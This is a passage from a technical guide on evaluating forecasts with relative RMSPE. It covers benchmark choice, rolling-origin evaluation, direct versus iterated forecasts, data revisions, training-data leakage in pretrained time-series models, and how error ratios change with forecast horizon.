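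The selection probably worked against their own model, since the best of 14 competitors has usually had some luck. The p-values are still hard to interpret, because a test of two forecasts assumes that nobody looked at their errors before choosing the pair. A buyer of allowances also could not have known in advance which method would be best at each horizon. The comparison with a random walk does not have this difficulty. At five days, their forecast had an out-of-sample R-squared of 15.5% against the random walk, or a relative RMSPE of 0.92. The differences they report imply a ratio of about 0.97 against the best competitor at that horizon.

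Ebrahim and colleagues' simulation shows that comparing a model with a fixed benchmark can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing it with the best benchmark in each scenario. They tested TimesFM-3 and five classical methods in 36 scenarios, each with 200 simulated series. In 180 comparisons with a fixed classical method, 132 differences were statistically significant, and 113 of those favored TimesFM-3. Against the best classical method in each scenario, 18 differences were significant, and 11 of those favored the classical method. This second comparison assumes a forecaster who always knows which classical method to use. They call its p-values "descriptive only" because they used the same simulated series to choose the benchmark and to run the test.

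They also checked how much selecting the best method biased the ratio. In its worst scenario, TimesFM-3's error was 1.31 times that of the best method. When they picked the best method on half of the simulated series, the ratio on the other half was 1.32, so the bias was negligible. This check works well with 200 independent series per scenario, but a macroeconomist has only one history. Splitting it in two leaves few forecasts in each half, and a recession may fall in only one of them.

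The usual remedy is to name the benchmark before computing any test errors, or to select it using earlier data. Gogas's software takes the second approach, comparing the random walk with the historical mean on the training period alone and using the more accurate one as the benchmark for the test. For the M4 series, it selected the random walk about nine times out of ten. The selected benchmark can still be the less accurate of the two in the test period if the series behaves differently there, but the new model's performance cannot influence the choice.

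## Producing forecast errors that can be compared

A relative RMSPE compares two methods fairly only if both forecast the same target from the same information on the same dates. Most published ratios come from a pseudo-out-of-sample evaluation, in which the evaluator makes a forecast at each past date using only earlier data, then compares it with the actual outcome.

### Replaying history step by step

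1. Fix the target: the series, its transformation, the horizon and the published figure that will count as the outcome.
2. Split the sample by time, with enough data before the first forecast origin to estimate both methods.
3. Estimate the model and the benchmark on data up to the origin.
4. Forecast h periods ahead with each.
5. Move the origin forward one period and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the outcomes run out.
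6. For each method and horizon, square the errors, average them and take the square root. Then divide the model's result by the benchmark's.

The third step applies to more than the coefficients. Stock and Watson require every specification choice, including the number of lags and any preliminary processing, to use only data up to the origin. For instance, the output gap is the distance of output from its trend, and the usual smoothing methods use later observations to estimate that trend. Stock and Watson replaced those observations with forecasts made at the origin. Standardizing a series with its full-sample mean would also break this rule, because that mean includes later observations.

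Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2023), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, contrast this moving origin with a fixed one, which gives only one error at each horizon. A moving origin gives many, but fewer at long horizons because the outcomes of the latest forecasts fall after the data end. With data to December 2002 and monthly origins from January 1979, there are 285 errors at three months and 264 at 24 months.

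### Expanding and rolling windows

As the origin moves forward, the evaluator can use an expanding window, which always starts at the same observation, or a rolling window, which has a fixed length and so drops the oldest data. Economists also call the expanding-window approach recursive estimation. Stock and Watson's expanding windows for US inflation start in 1953, and their rolling windows cover ten years.

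Suppose inflation averaged 6% for 30 years and has averaged 2% for the last five. The mean over the expanding window is 5.4%, while the mean over a ten-year rolling window is 4.0%, much closer to the new level. But the rolling window leaves fewer observations for estimation. If inflation had instead varied randomly around a fixed mean throughout, estimating that mean from 40 quarters rather than 140 would raise the RMSPE by about 0.9%. For an autoregression with 12 lags and a constant, the increase would be about 10% by the usual approximation.

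Rolling windows therefore suit small models and unstable series. The model and the benchmark should normally use the same type of window, since otherwise a ratio below one may reflect that choice rather than the model's extra predictors.

### Direct and iterated forecasts

An autoregression can forecast 12 months ahead in two ways. The iterated method estimates a one-month equation and applies it 12 times, feeding each forecast into the next. For an AR(1), this multiplies the current deviation from the mean by φ¹². The direct method estimates a separate regression for each horizon:

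$$y_{t+h} = a_h + b_h y_t + \text{error}$$

It then applies the estimated coefficients to the latest value. The last outcome this regression can use at origin t is y at t, paired with the value h periods earlier.

The iterated method is more accurate if the one-month equation is correct, because it estimates the coefficients more precisely, but it compounds the error if the equation is wrong. Suppose half the variance of a series comes from a persistent component with φ = 0.95 and the other half from noise. The correlation between neighboring months is 0.475, so a 12-month iterated AR(1) forecast multiplies the current deviation from the mean by 0.475¹², which is almost zero. The actual correlation at 12 months is 0.27, which a direct regression would estimate. Ignoring estimation error, the direct forecast's RMSPE is about 4% lower.

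Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested which effect matters more in practice. They forecast 170 monthly US series with data from 1959 to 2002, starting in 1979 for most series and re-estimating on an expanding window at every origin. They used four lags, 12 lags, or a number chosen at each origin by the BIC or by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes extra lags less than the BIC does. The table shows the average ratio of the direct method's mean squared error to the iterated method's.

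| Series and lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All series, 4 lags | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All series, 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| All series, BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| All series, AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Prices, wages and money, 4 lags | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money, 12 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

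These are ratios of squared errors, so 1.10 means an RMSPE about 5% higher. The direct method did worse at 24 months with every choice of lags. It did clearly better only for the 35 series for prices, wages and money, and only when the autoregression was short. Marcellino and colleagues attribute this to long-lasting dynamics in those series that four lags cannot capture, much like the persistent component hidden by noise in the example above. With 12 lags the advantage disappeared. Iterated forecasts with lags chosen by the AIC performed best on average.

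In *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann use theory and simulation to reach a compatible conclusion. Iterated forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts may do better when the model has the wrong dynamics.

The choice between direct and iterated forecasts can decide whether a new model appears to beat the benchmark. Suppose that, for a price series forecast 12 months ahead with four lags, the ratio of the direct method's mean squared error to the iterated method's is 0.87, the average for such series. The direct method's RMSPE is then 7% lower. A new model with a relative RMSPE of 0.95 against the iterated autoregression would have a relative RMSPE of 1.02 against the direct one. A description of the benchmark as "AR(4)" is therefore incomplete unless it also states which method was used.

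### Growth in month h or growth over h months

A "12-month-ahead forecast of growth" can mean growth in the twelfth month alone or average growth over all 12 months. The two targets can give very different RMSPE ratios even when the model, the benchmark and the data are the same.

Suppose monthly growth follows an AR(1) with φ = 0.8, and the forecaster knows both φ and the mean. For growth in month h alone, the relative RMSPE against the historical mean is

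$$\sqrt{1-\varphi^{2h}}$$

which is 0.998 at 12 months, almost no improvement. For average growth over the 12 months, the ratio is 0.897. The average includes the next few months, which the model can predict well, whereas the twelfth month on its own is nearly unpredictable. A reader who took the second figure as evidence of skill a year ahead would be crediting the model with distant foresight for what is mostly short-range accuracy.

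Averages do not always make a model look better, because a persistent bias counts for more in them. This probably happened with the autoregression in the inflation study by Medeiros and colleagues.

For a series in logarithms, forecasts of the level and forecasts of average growth give the same relative RMSPE. The error in the level 12 months ahead equals the error in total growth over those months, because the forecaster knows the starting level. Dividing total growth by 12 to get the average also divides both models' RMSPEs by 12, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

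### Revised data and the choice of outcome

Agencies publish a first estimate of GDP growth within weeks of a quarter's end and revise it repeatedly, so today's data on past quarters differ from the data available at the time. Carriero and colleagues cite an average absolute revision of more than one percentage point at an annual rate. A dataset as it stood on a particular date is called a vintage, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive of vintages called ALFRED.

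Testing a model on today's data gives it revised figures that forecasters didn't have, which can make predictors look more useful than they were. Carriero and colleagues cite Ghysels and coauthors, who found that macroeconomic variables predicted bond returns much less well with the data available at the time. A strict evaluation therefore gives both the model and the benchmark the data vintage from each forecast origin, as Carriero and colleagues did in their own test.

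The evaluator must also decide which published figure counts as the outcome. The first release is available quickly and is what users of the forecast will see. The latest figure is usually a better measure of what happened, but it may reflect definitions adopted after the forecast was made. A compromise is to use the figure published after a fixed delay.

Suppose a model's RMSPE against the first release of GDP growth is 1.6 percentage points and the benchmark's is 2.0, a ratio of 0.80. If later revisions have a root mean square of 1.25 points and are uncorrelated with either method's errors, they add the same amount to both mean squared errors, and the ratio against the revised figures rises to 0.86. The model's apparent improvement falls from 20% to 14%, although the forecasts and their ranking are unchanged.

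Epidemiologists face the same problem with reported cases and deaths. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* repeated its whole evaluation with a second source of outcomes and found broadly similar results. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* instead excluded forecasts for any week whose figure later changed by more than 5%, and for the week after. This avoids penalizing forecasters for reporting errors, but the scores then cover only weeks with reliable data. If a second source exists, repeating the evaluation with it is more informative than excluding weeks.

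### Identical origins and missing forecasts

The number of forecasts cancels out of the relative RMSPE only when the model and the benchmark have the same forecast origins. Forecasts can be missing because a team joined late, skipped a week or had a program failure. The gaps matter most when they fall in periods that are unusually hard or easy to forecast. In this made-up example, the errors are in deaths per week, and model A has no forecasts for the two weeks of a surge.

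| Method | Error in each of weeks 1–4 | Error in each of weeks 5–6 | RMSPE over available weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 10 | 40 | 24.5 |
| Model A | 11 | missing | 11.0 |
| Model B | 9 | 32 | 19.9 |

In each of the four weeks that both methods forecast, model A's error was 10% larger than the benchmark's, so the correct ratio is 1.10. Dividing 11.0 by 24.5 gives a ratio of 0.45, which wrongly implies that model A reduced the error by more than half.

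Restricting the comparison to shared dates is enough for one model and one benchmark, but many models may have too few dates in common. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, using forecasts that independent teams sent to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Over 79 weeks, the number of models with submitted forecasts of deaths grew from four to an average of about 41 a week in 2021. Twenty-eight models met the criteria for evaluation, with forecasts for up to 55 locations.

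The Hub's solution was to compare the models in pairs. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and applies it to European forecasts. For each pair, the evaluator divides one model's average score by the other's, using only the dates that both models forecast. A model's overall score is the geometric mean of its ratios to all the others. The evaluator then divides this by the reference model's overall score, so that the reference model scores one. The Hubs used the weighted interval score, which assesses a range of possible outcomes instead of a single number, but the method works equally well with RMSPEs.

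In the example, model A's ratio is 1.10 against the benchmark and 1.22 against model B, and model B's ratio against the benchmark is 0.81. If each method's geometric mean also includes its ratio to itself, which is one, the final scores are 1.06 for model A and 0.84 for model B. This removes model A's false advantage, but its score no longer matches the 1.10 from a direct comparison with the benchmark because it now depends partly on which other models are included.

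Pairwise comparison also cannot show how model A would have done in the surge. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* is right to say only that the method "helps account for missing forecasts". A model that submits forecasts only when it is likely to do well against its rivals will still look too good.

### Matching the forecast to squared error

Squared and absolute error reward different forecasts. For an uncertain outcome y, the expected squared error of a forecast f is

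$$E[(y-f)^2] = \text{Var}(y) + (E[y]-f)^2$$

so the best forecast is the mean. The best forecast for absolute error is the median. When outcomes are symmetric the two coincide, but when they are skewed, a model trained on absolute error is at a disadvantage in a table of relative RMSPEs.

Daily rainfall is an extreme case. Suppose that 73% of days are dry and the remaining 27% each bring 10 mm of rain. The median is zero and the mean is 2.7 mm.

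| Forecast for every day | Mean absolute error (mm) | RMSPE (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 0 mm | 2.70 | 5.20 |
| Mean, 2.7 mm | 3.94 | 4.44 |

The median forecast has a 32% lower absolute error and a 17% higher RMSPE. Neither method knows more about the weather.

Real rain gauges behave similarly. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) tested Chronos, a family of pretrained forecasting models, on US gauges where about 73% of days were dry. The median forecast was zero on most days, and one version's mean absolute scaled error was 0.6398, exactly the score of a forecast of no rain, so the measure could hardly distinguish good models from bad ones.

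Hewamalage and colleagues criticize comparisons that score every method on absolute error when only the paper's own method was trained to minimize it. The relative RMSPE scores squared error, which usually favors the benchmark, because an autoregression fitted by least squares is trained to minimize squared error. Many pretrained models learn to forecast quantiles. Carriero and colleagues' model, for example, uses a loss that weights errors above and below the forecast according to the quantile, so its central forecast is a median. The disadvantage should be small for roughly symmetric growth rates, because their median is close to their mean.

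Retraining is often unnecessary, because a model that forecasts a whole distribution can also provide its mean. An evaluator who reports relative RMSPEs should use that mean. If only a median is available, it helps to also report the ratio of absolute errors.

### Pretrained models that may have trained on the test period

An autoregression re-estimated at each forecast origin uses only data up to that origin. A pretrained forecasting model may have been trained on later data, because its developers trained it once on a large collection of series that can extend past the evaluator's origins. This leakage can reduce the model's errors but not the benchmark's, which makes the relative RMSPE too low.

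Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish direct leakage, where the test series was in the training data, from indirect leakage, where the training data included related series from the same period. They traced 401 datasets through 22 published models and found that only 6% had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of them. Datasets also circulate under several names or in rescaled versions, so comparing dataset names can miss an overlap.

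One experiment measured indirect leakage by training a small neural network to forecast the S&P 500 in 2020 without training it on that index. One version was trained on seven other stock indexes up to December 2019, and the other on the same indexes up to December 2020. Through the start of May, a period that includes the pandemic crash, the second version's mean absolute error averaged about 190 points, compared with 217 for the first, and it was better in eight of ten runs. After that, the two versions' errors were almost equal. The seven indexes included the Dow Jones, which moves very closely with the S&P 500, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect is possible than of how large it usually is.

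Direct leakage varies greatly between models. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, compared 137 datasets with the documented training sources of six models. The share that had leaked ranged from 8.8% for TimesFM 2.0 to 96.4% for the first version of Moirai. The pool deliberately included a pretraining collection, so these rates are not typical of a benchmark, but a ranking on such a pool would clearly favor some models over others.

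Detecting leakage without those records is difficult. A low error is weak evidence of leakage, since a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast anyway. Li and colleagues trained each model briefly on the suspect data and measured how quickly its error fell relative to how far its parameters moved, expecting faster learning on data the model had already seen. Their best version had an average correlation of 0.125 with the documented labels, where zero is chance and one is perfect. This was better than the alternatives they tried, but far too weak to rule out leakage.

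Yang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that direct leakage can be harmless. They checked value by value that certain rain-gauge records were in Chronos's released training files, then compared them with records from nearby gauges in the same years. The records in the training files were, if anything, harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, they ruled out an advantage for those records of more than about 5% to 6% in the model's own training loss.

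A second experiment suggests why the effect was small. Yang and colleagues planted copies of rainfall records in new training data and found that, for most models, the copies had a detectable effect only after between 8 and 80 exposures. They estimate that Chronos's original training covered each day of the gauge records only about once.

This result does not settle the question for macroeconomics, because it covers only one variable and one family of models and does not use an RMSPE. The nearby gauges also recorded many of the same storms, so the comparison cannot measure all indirect leakage. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers retrained Moirai without the training portions of a benchmark's datasets. The original Moirai, which had seen those portions, forecast better on most of the affected datasets, especially at longer horizons. Since many macroeconomic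 improvements are only a few percent, even modest leakage could account for a ratio of 0.97.

Meyer and colleagues recommend testing models only on observations dated after the latest training data used by any of them. This rule prevents both forms of leakage, but it leaves few forecasts of slow-moving economic series, because a quarterly series has only four new outcomes a year. Retraining at every forecast origin on the data available at that time keeps the longer history, but is practical only for small models.

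## How the ratio changes as the horizon lengthens

A model's relative RMSPE can rise or fall steadily with the horizon simply because the benchmark's errors grow at a different rate from the model's. This is easiest to see in an AR(1) series, because the errors of all the simple forecasts have exact formulas.

### Three forecasts of one series

If a series follows the same AR(1) as in the benchmark comparison, with mean μ, persistence φ and shocks ε of variance σ², its value h periods after the forecast origin is

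$$y_{t+h} = \mu + \varphi^h (y_t - \mu) + \varepsilon_{t+h} + \varphi\,\varepsilon_{t+h-1} + \dots + \varphi^{h-1}\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

A forecaster who knows μ and φ predicts the first two terms and misses only the shocks. The mean squared error is therefore σ² at one period, σ²(1 + φ²) at two and σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴) at three. As *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes, this sum levels off at σ²/(1 − φ²), which is the variance of the series. If V is that variance, the mean squared error at h periods is V(1 − φ²ʰ).

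The random walk forecast misses by the change in the series between the origin and the target date. The two values each have variance V, and their covariance is φʰV, so the variance of the change is V + V − 2φʰV. The historical mean, if the forecaster knows it exactly, misses by V at every horizon:

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{AR}} = V(1-\varphi^{2h}), \qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{RW}} = 2V(1-\varphi^h), \qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{mean}} = V$$

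Because 1 − φ²ʰ equals (1 − φʰ)(1 + φʰ), the relative RMSPE of the AR(1) forecast is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\varphi^h}{2}}\ \text{ against the random walk, and }\ \sqrt{1-\varphi^{2h}}\ \text{ against the mean.}$$

With monthly data and φ = 0.9, the ratios are as follows.

| Horizon (months) | AR(1) / random walk | AR(1) / mean | Random walk / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.436 | 0.447 |
| 3 | 0.930 | 0.685 | 0.736 |
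| 6 | 0.875 | 0.847 | 0.968 |
| 12 | 0.801 | 0.959 | 1.198 |
| 24 | 0.735 | 0.997 | 1.357 |
| Limit | 0.707 | 1.000 | 1.414 |

The AR(1)'s advantage over the random walk grows from 2.5% at one month to 20% at twelve, while its advantage over the mean shrinks from 56% to 4%. The AR(1) forecasts are identical in both columns. Their errors grow with the horizon, but the random walk's errors grow faster and the mean's do not grow at all.

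When the benchmark is a random walk, a ratio that falls with the horizon is therefore weak evidence of long-range skill. On this series, a constant forecast at the mean would have a relative RMSPE of 0.83 at 12 months, almost as good as the AR(1)'s 0.80. But the fall depends on the mean being right. If the series has settled at a new level, the random walk can remain the better forecast for much longer.

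The last column also shows when the mean becomes a harder benchmark to beat than the random walk. The two are equally accurate at the horizon where φʰ is one half, which is the time a shock takes to lose half its effect. This horizon is between six and seven months at φ = 0.9 and about 34 months at φ = 0.98.

These results extend beyond AR(1) series. For any series with a stable mean and variance, the autocorrelation at lag h (the correlation between values h periods apart) can replace φʰ in the formulas. *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology* (2019) identifies this autocorrelation as the main guide to whether the mean or the last value is the better reference. Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, use it to weight the two:

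$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = \rho(h)\,y_t + [1-\rho(h)]\,\mu$$

Here ρ(h) is the autocorrelation at lag h. This is a direct AR(1) forecast, which meteorologists call the climatology–persistence combination. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, compared it with climatology and persistence alone. The combination is more accurate than either, so skill scores measured against it are lower.

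### The square root of two as a warning sign

At a long enough horizon, the latest value carries no information about the outcome. The random walk forecast and the outcome are like two independent draws from a distribution with variance V, so the difference between them has variance 2V. Forecasting the mean gives an expected squared error of V, so the ratio of the random walk's RMSPE to the mean's tends to √2, or about 1.41. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) describes the same limit for weather, and counts a forecast as useful only if it beats both the random walk and the mean.

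The ratio can exceed its long-horizon limit. If a series has a strong seasonal pattern, values six months apart may have a correlation of −0.5, and the random walk's RMSPE is then √3, or about 1.73, times that of the mean forecast.

The same reasoning applies to any unbiased forecast that varies as much as the outcome but is uncorrelated with it, so an RMSPE near 1.41 times the target's standard deviation can indicate a fault. *Replicating Goulet Coulombe et al. (2021)*, from the Python package macroforecast, documents an example from an attempt to reproduce a published study that forecast ten US series up to 24 months ahead. The study's benchmark was an autoregression with added factors. The replication's ratios differed from the published ones by an average of about 0.03 at one month and about 0.17 at 24 months.

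For unemployment, the target at the longest horizon was the average monthly change over the next 24 months. Its standard deviation was 0.0712 percentage points, according to an earlier version of the macroforecast notes. The benchmark's RMSPE was 0.1016, or 1.43 times as large.

The problem was how the program extended the series of 24-month averages. At each origin, the latest average it could use covered the previous 24 months. Neighboring averages share 23 of their 24 months, so the program estimated a persistence of almost one and carried the old average forward. These forecasts varied as much as the outcomes and were almost uncorrelated with them.

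The developers then changed the benchmark to predict the 24-month average directly from recent monthly changes. Its RMSPE fell to 0.0726, about one standard deviation. They also corrected a second fault, which had removed the factors, and the RMSPE fell to 0.0665, close to the published 0.068.

The faulty benchmark's RMSPE was the denominator, so every competitor looked better than it should have. A method exactly as accurate as the corrected benchmark would have had a ratio of 0.65 at 24 months. The earlier notes had attributed most of the long-horizon gap to differences between the R and Python versions of random forests. Dividing the benchmark's RMSPE by the target's standard deviation takes a few seconds and would have pointed to the benchmark instead.

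Even without a fault, how the benchmark is built can change the ratio substantially at long horizons. For housing starts at 24 months, macroforecast first divided an autoregression's RMSPE by that of a factor benchmark that averaged 24 separate monthly forecasts, which gave a ratio of about 0.89. Dividing by the direct version of the benchmark, as the original study did, gave about 1.57.

### Why many ratios approach one

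At long horizons, an AR(1) with a stable mean gives almost the same forecast as the mean itself, and so does any other model whose forecasts return to that mean. The mean squared errors of the model and the AR(1) then both approach V, the variance of the outcome, so their ratio approaches one, however different the models are at short horizons. A ratio of 1.00 against an AR(1) two years ahead may mean only that neither forecasts the outcome better than its average does.

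Estimation error can raise the larger model's relative RMSPE above one. Suppose that monthly growth, with variance V, is unpredictable a year ahead, and that both models forecast it with a direct regression on 120 months of data. By the usual approximation, each estimated coefficient adds V/120 to the mean squared error. A benchmark with a constant and one lag then has a mean squared error of about 1.02V, and a model with ten additional predictors has one of 1.10V, so the relative RMSPE is 1.04. At one month, the additional predictors may reduce the error by more than estimating their coefficients increases it, but at 12 months they only add estimation error.

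This problem affects iterated AR(1) forecasts less, because the estimated φʰ is close to zero at long horizons even if the estimate of φ is somewhat wrong. This may help explain why direct forecasts did poorly at 24 months in the study by Marcellino and colleagues.

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, use simulations to show the effect of estimation. In one, they forecast an AR(1) series with an estimated AR(1), using at least 100 observations for estimation and 50 for scoring. The mean squared error was 0.88 of the series' variance at one period, 1.03 at two, 1.06 at three and 1.07 at four. The model did worse than a constant from the second period on, even though it had the right form. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model because they measured the variance around the test-period mean. This matters less with 100 test observations, and the figure at four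 periods was then 1.04.

The ratio approaches one only if both methods return to the same mean. In the earlier example, where inflation fell from 6% to 2%, the expanding-window mean was 5.4% and the rolling-window mean was 4.0%. Suppose inflation now varies around 2% with a standard deviation of one point. The rolling mean's squared error is 1 + 2.0² = 5.0, and the expanding mean's is 1 + 3.4² = 12.6, so the rolling mean's relative RMSPE is 0.63 at every horizon. A low ratio at a long horizon can therefore come entirely from a better estimate of the average level, even if the method cannot predict movements around it. That estimate is still valuable to a central bank, but the low ratio doesn't show that the method can foresee a recession two years ahead.

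### What the same ratio means at different horizons

How much a model with a relative RMSPE of 0.97 adds to what the AR(1) already predicts depends on the horizon. If a method has relative RMSPE r against the AR(1), the share of the series' variance that it explains is

$$R^2(h) = 1 - r^2\,(1-\varphi^{2h})$$

With φ = 0.9 and r = 0.97 at every horizon, this gives the following shares.

| Horizon (months) | Share explained by the AR(1) | Share explained by the model | Difference |
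|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.282 | 0.325 | 0.042 |
| 12 | 0.080 | 0.134 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 0.065 | 0.059 |

At one month, the AR(1) forecast is already accurate and the model adds little to it. At 12 months, the model explains two thirds more of the variance than the AR(1) does, although 87% remains unexplained.

Correlations lead to the same conclusion. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, show that if forecasts are unbiased and scaled to minimize squared error, their relative RMSPE against the climatology–persistence combination is

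$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{corr}^2}{1-\rho(h)^2}}$$

where corr is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. To reach 0.97 at one month, a model has to raise this correlation from 0.900 to 0.906. At 12 months it has to raise it from 0.28 to 0.37.

Very low ratios are hard to achieve at long horizons. For a ratio of 0.75 at one month, a model would have to explain 89% of the variance, compared with the AR(1)'s 81%. At 12 months, it would have to explain 48%, compared with the AR(1)'s 8%. A simple average of ratios across horizons hides these differences.

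Explained variance is harder to define for a series with no fixed mean, because its variance grows without limit. Diebold and Kilian, in *Measuring Predictability*, replace the variance with the expected loss of a distant forecast. Their measure is one minus the ratio of the expected loss at a short horizon j to the expected loss at a longer horizon k. For a random walk and squared errors, it equals 1 − j/k. The measure resembles one minus a squared relative RMSPE, but its denominator is the loss from the same model's longer-horizon forecast instead of a competing method's forecast.

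They applied it to US private investment, with a distant horizon of 40 quarters. Estimated predictability was close to 80% one quarter ahead, about 20% a year ahead and essentially zero beyond two years. The confidence intervals were often rather wide. If these estimates are right, a new model with a ratio of 0.97 against their autoregression would raise predictability from 80% to about 81% at one quarter, and from 20% to about 25% at one year.

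### How far ahead forecasts are informative

Breitung and Knüppel developed a test for the horizon at which forecasts stop being informative. The null hypothesis is that the forecast's mean squared error is at least as large as the variance of the target, so that a constant forecast at the mean would do as well or better. The evaluator starts with the shortest horizon and tests longer ones in turn until the test fails to reject this hypothesis. The estimated limit is the horizon just before that one.

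The test has two versions. One adapts the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard test for a difference in average forecast loss, to compare the mean squared error with the variance of the outcome. The other regresses outcomes on forecasts and checks whether the slope is positive. The regression version can classify a biased forecast as informative if it moves with the outcome, even when its errors are larger than those of a constant forecast.

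They applied both tests to average forecasts from Consensus Economics for the G7 countries and the euro area, using at most 79 quarters of data from between 1996 and 2016. For quarter-on-quarter GDP growth, the median limit was 1.5 quarters ahead on the first test and two on the second. Limits for individual countries ranged from one to three quarters on the first test, and reached four quarters for France and five for Italy on the second.

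The median limit for year-on-year inflation was three quarters, but much of this came from how the annual rate is calculated. The annual rate three quarters ahead still includes price changes in the current quarter, and forecasters already know something about those because they respond late in the quarter. Breitung and Knüppel therefore expected a limit of at least three quarters, and took the result as a sign that informative inflation forecasts are hard to make. Longer-range forecasts may add little information because they are close to average inflation. In 2016, those for the US settled at about 2.3%, almost exactly the average over the evaluation period.

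How long GDP forecasts stay informative also depends on how the target is defined. Galbraith and Tkacz found that forecasts of quarter-on-quarter growth were barely informative beyond one quarter, while forecasts of year-on-year growth were informative for about four quarters.

The estimated limit is probably too short when predictability is weak or the sample is small, because failing to reject the hypothesis does not prove it. In a simulation with 50 forecasts and weak predictability one period ahead, the first test missed the predictability in 50% of runs and the second in 67%. The limit also applies only to the forecasts tested, so a method with better information might predict further ahead. Still, in the 2021 journal version, Breitung and Knüppel keep the general conclusion that these macroeconomic forecasts are barely informative beyond two to four quarters. If a limit of two quarters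 is roughly right for GDP growth, a comparison of models at eight quarters mostly compares their estimated means.

### Why smooth weather forecasts score well at long range

The more uncertain the outcome, the closer to the mean a forecast must stay to minimize its squared error. Machine-learning weather models are a clear example because many are trained to minimize this error. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) show why with a simple calculation in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*. Suppose a forecast has correlation c with the outcome and the same variance, V, as the real weather. Its mean squared error is then 2V(1 − c). Multiplying the forecast's deviations from the mean by c reduces the error to V(1 − c²), the lowest value that rescaling can achieve.

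These are the random walk and AR(1) formulas with c in place of φʰ. Although the smooth and realistic forecasts contain the same information, the smooth forecast's relative RMSPE against the realistic one is 0.97 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87 at 0.5.

A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for missing the real storm and again for predicting one where there was none. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives the squared error for a wave-shaped pattern of amplitude A as A²(1 − cos d), where d is the displacement as an angle. Leaving the pattern out gives a squared error of A²/2. Leaving it out therefore gives a lower error once the displacement exceeds a sixth of the wavelength, which is only about 33 km for a pattern with a wavelength of 200 km.

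Subich and colleagues found that five-day forecasts from GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind, had lost a quarter of the natural variance at a wavelength of about 1,250 km. They retrained the model with a loss function that penalizes lost variability separately from poor correlation. By their estimate, the forecasts were then realistic down to scales of about 160 km. The retrained model located tropical cyclones as well as the original and no longer made them too weak.

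*Learning to Advect* (2026) shows how smoothing can affect ratios across horizons. Its table divides models' 2020 errors for geopotential at 500 hPa, a measure of large-scale pressure patterns about 5.5 km above the ground, by those of HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European weather center ECMWF. PARADIS is the paper's own machine-learning model, and Baguan is another whose forecasts become much smoother after about five days. GenCast produces many possible forecasts, but the table uses only one.

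| Forecast | 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARADIS | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Baguan | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| One GenCast forecast | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Climatology | 16.89 | 5.91 | 2.67 | 1.02 |

PARADIS has a smaller error than Baguan through five days, but at ten days Baguan's error is 16% smaller. The single GenCast forecast, which is much sharper, does slightly worse than climatology at ten days. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) attributes a similar penalty for its own sharp forecasts to the atmosphere's limited predictability, which favors blurry forecasts.

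By a rough calculation, smoothing could account for about two thirds of Baguan's advantage over PARADIS at ten days. PARADIS's ten-day RMSPE is 0.91 of climatology's, and Baguan's is 0.76. If PARADIS's forecasts vary as much as the real weather, their correlation with the outcome is about 0.59, and multiplying their departures from climatology by 0.59 would lower the ratio to 0.81. The true share is probably smaller, because PARADIS may already smooth a little.

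Smoothing is appropriate when the user wants the expected value, because that value minimizes expected squared error. Someone planning for average energy demand may prefer a smoothed forecast, but a forecaster warning of dangerous winds needs realistic extremes, which a low RMSPE at ten days does not guarantee.

Evaluators can separate information from smoothing by rescaling every forecast before comparing them. Mayer and Yang's formula does this using only correlations. In their day-ahead solar power example, the forecasts with the lowest squared error had a ratio of 0.639 against the climatology–persistence combination, and those with the lowest absolute error had a ratio of 0.664. After rescaling, the ratios were 0.636 and 0.639, so the two sets were almost equally informative. However, the rescaled ratio shows what a forecast could achieve after correction, so a badly biased forecast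 can still score well on it.

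## Reading a published table of ratios

Carriero and colleagues compared five models with an AR(1) on their 123 monthly US series, using real-time data and forecast origins from August 1999 to December 2024. They measured errors against the figures published about six months after the target date, and left out forecasts for January to June 2020.

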